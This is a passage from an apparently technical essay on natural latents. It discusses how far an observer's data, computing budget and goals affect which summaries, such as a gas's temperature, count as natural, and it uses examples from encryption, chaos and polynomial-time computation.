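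The mind has its own beliefs in a usable form, while an outside scientist has only encrypted data. Without the key, the scientist can't connect those beliefs with anything observable, so they wouldn't be a readable latent in the scientist's world model. This difference doesn't come from computing power, which may be the same for both. It doesn't depend on consciousness either, since the same point applies to a storm in an encrypted weather simulation.

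### Data, computing budgets and goals

The disagreement about observers combines three separate claims. The table shows how each applies to the gas.

| What naturalness might depend on | The gas | Role in the definition of a natural latent |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Exact snapshots share the whole microscopic state, but rough ones share little besides the conserved quantities | The definition refers to particular observables and their probabilities |
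| Computing budget | An unlimited reasoner could use the gas's history to infer details that others treat as random | The budget enters when K^t replaces K |
| Goals | Someone may care about one particle and not about pressure | None |

The definition includes dependence on data, so Soto's point about sensors is correct, and Wentworth can accept it without giving up anything he has proved. Agreement between observers then depends on how similar their data are. Chaos helps observers agree because it makes large differences in precision almost irrelevant after a short time.

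Naturalness can also depend on an observer's computing budget, even when two observers have identical data. Alice and Bob record the same encrypted broadcast, but only Alice finds the temperature in it. This dependence is a problem for the claim that natural latents belong to the physical system alone, since the system and the measurements are the same for both.

An agent's goals affect which natural latents it learns and which data it collects, but not which variables mediate or which are redundant. Goals matter more when resources are scarce. An agent that can store everything its observations share doesn't need to choose, but one with little memory must drop something, and which information it can lose with the least harm depends on its goals. Harwood's short programs must make this kind of choice, while a program with a rule for every pixel doesn't need to choose categories under either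 way of scoring. Kosoy's criticism is therefore strongest for limited agents.

### Whether polynomial time is enough

Naturalness depends less on the observer if it is defined relative to a whole class of budgets, such as polynomial time. Ordinary computers can emulate each other with at most a polynomial slowdown, so this class doesn't depend on a computer's design. If inverting a function takes more than polynomial time, the function's input is hidden from every observer limited to polynomial time.

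When the difficulty grows exponentially, this agreement extends to actual computers. For the idealised permutation of 1,000-bit strings, allowing a thousand times as many steps shortens the program that recovers an input from about 960 bits to only about 950. Observers with very different computers therefore need programs of almost the same length, for much the same reason that measuring a pinball's position more precisely lets an observer predict only a few more bounces.

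The class itself depends on physics, however. An observer with a large quantum computer could recover two primes from their product in polynomial time, which may not be possible for an observer limited to ordinary computers.

A polynomial-time bound restricts how computing time grows with the size of a problem, but sets no time limit for a particular box of gas. Simulating the molecules from their exact starting state takes polynomial time, even with the extra digits that chaos requires. An observer with exact data and only this bound could therefore predict every collision, and would need more than temperature to capture the information that successive snapshots share. Yet simulating a litre of air this way is far beyond any real computer. For temperature to be a sufficient summary, the observer must have either a much stricter computational limit or imprecise data.

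A tarantula, a person and a data centre all run in polynomial time, but they differ greatly in how much they can compute. The networks that Finzi and colleagues trained on cellular automata also ran in polynomial time, yet with a larger compute budget, step-by-step simulation worked better than direct prediction. For problems where the number of steps needed grows slowly, a thousandfold difference in speed can determine which latents an observer is able to use, so one has to state the budget as a number of steps.
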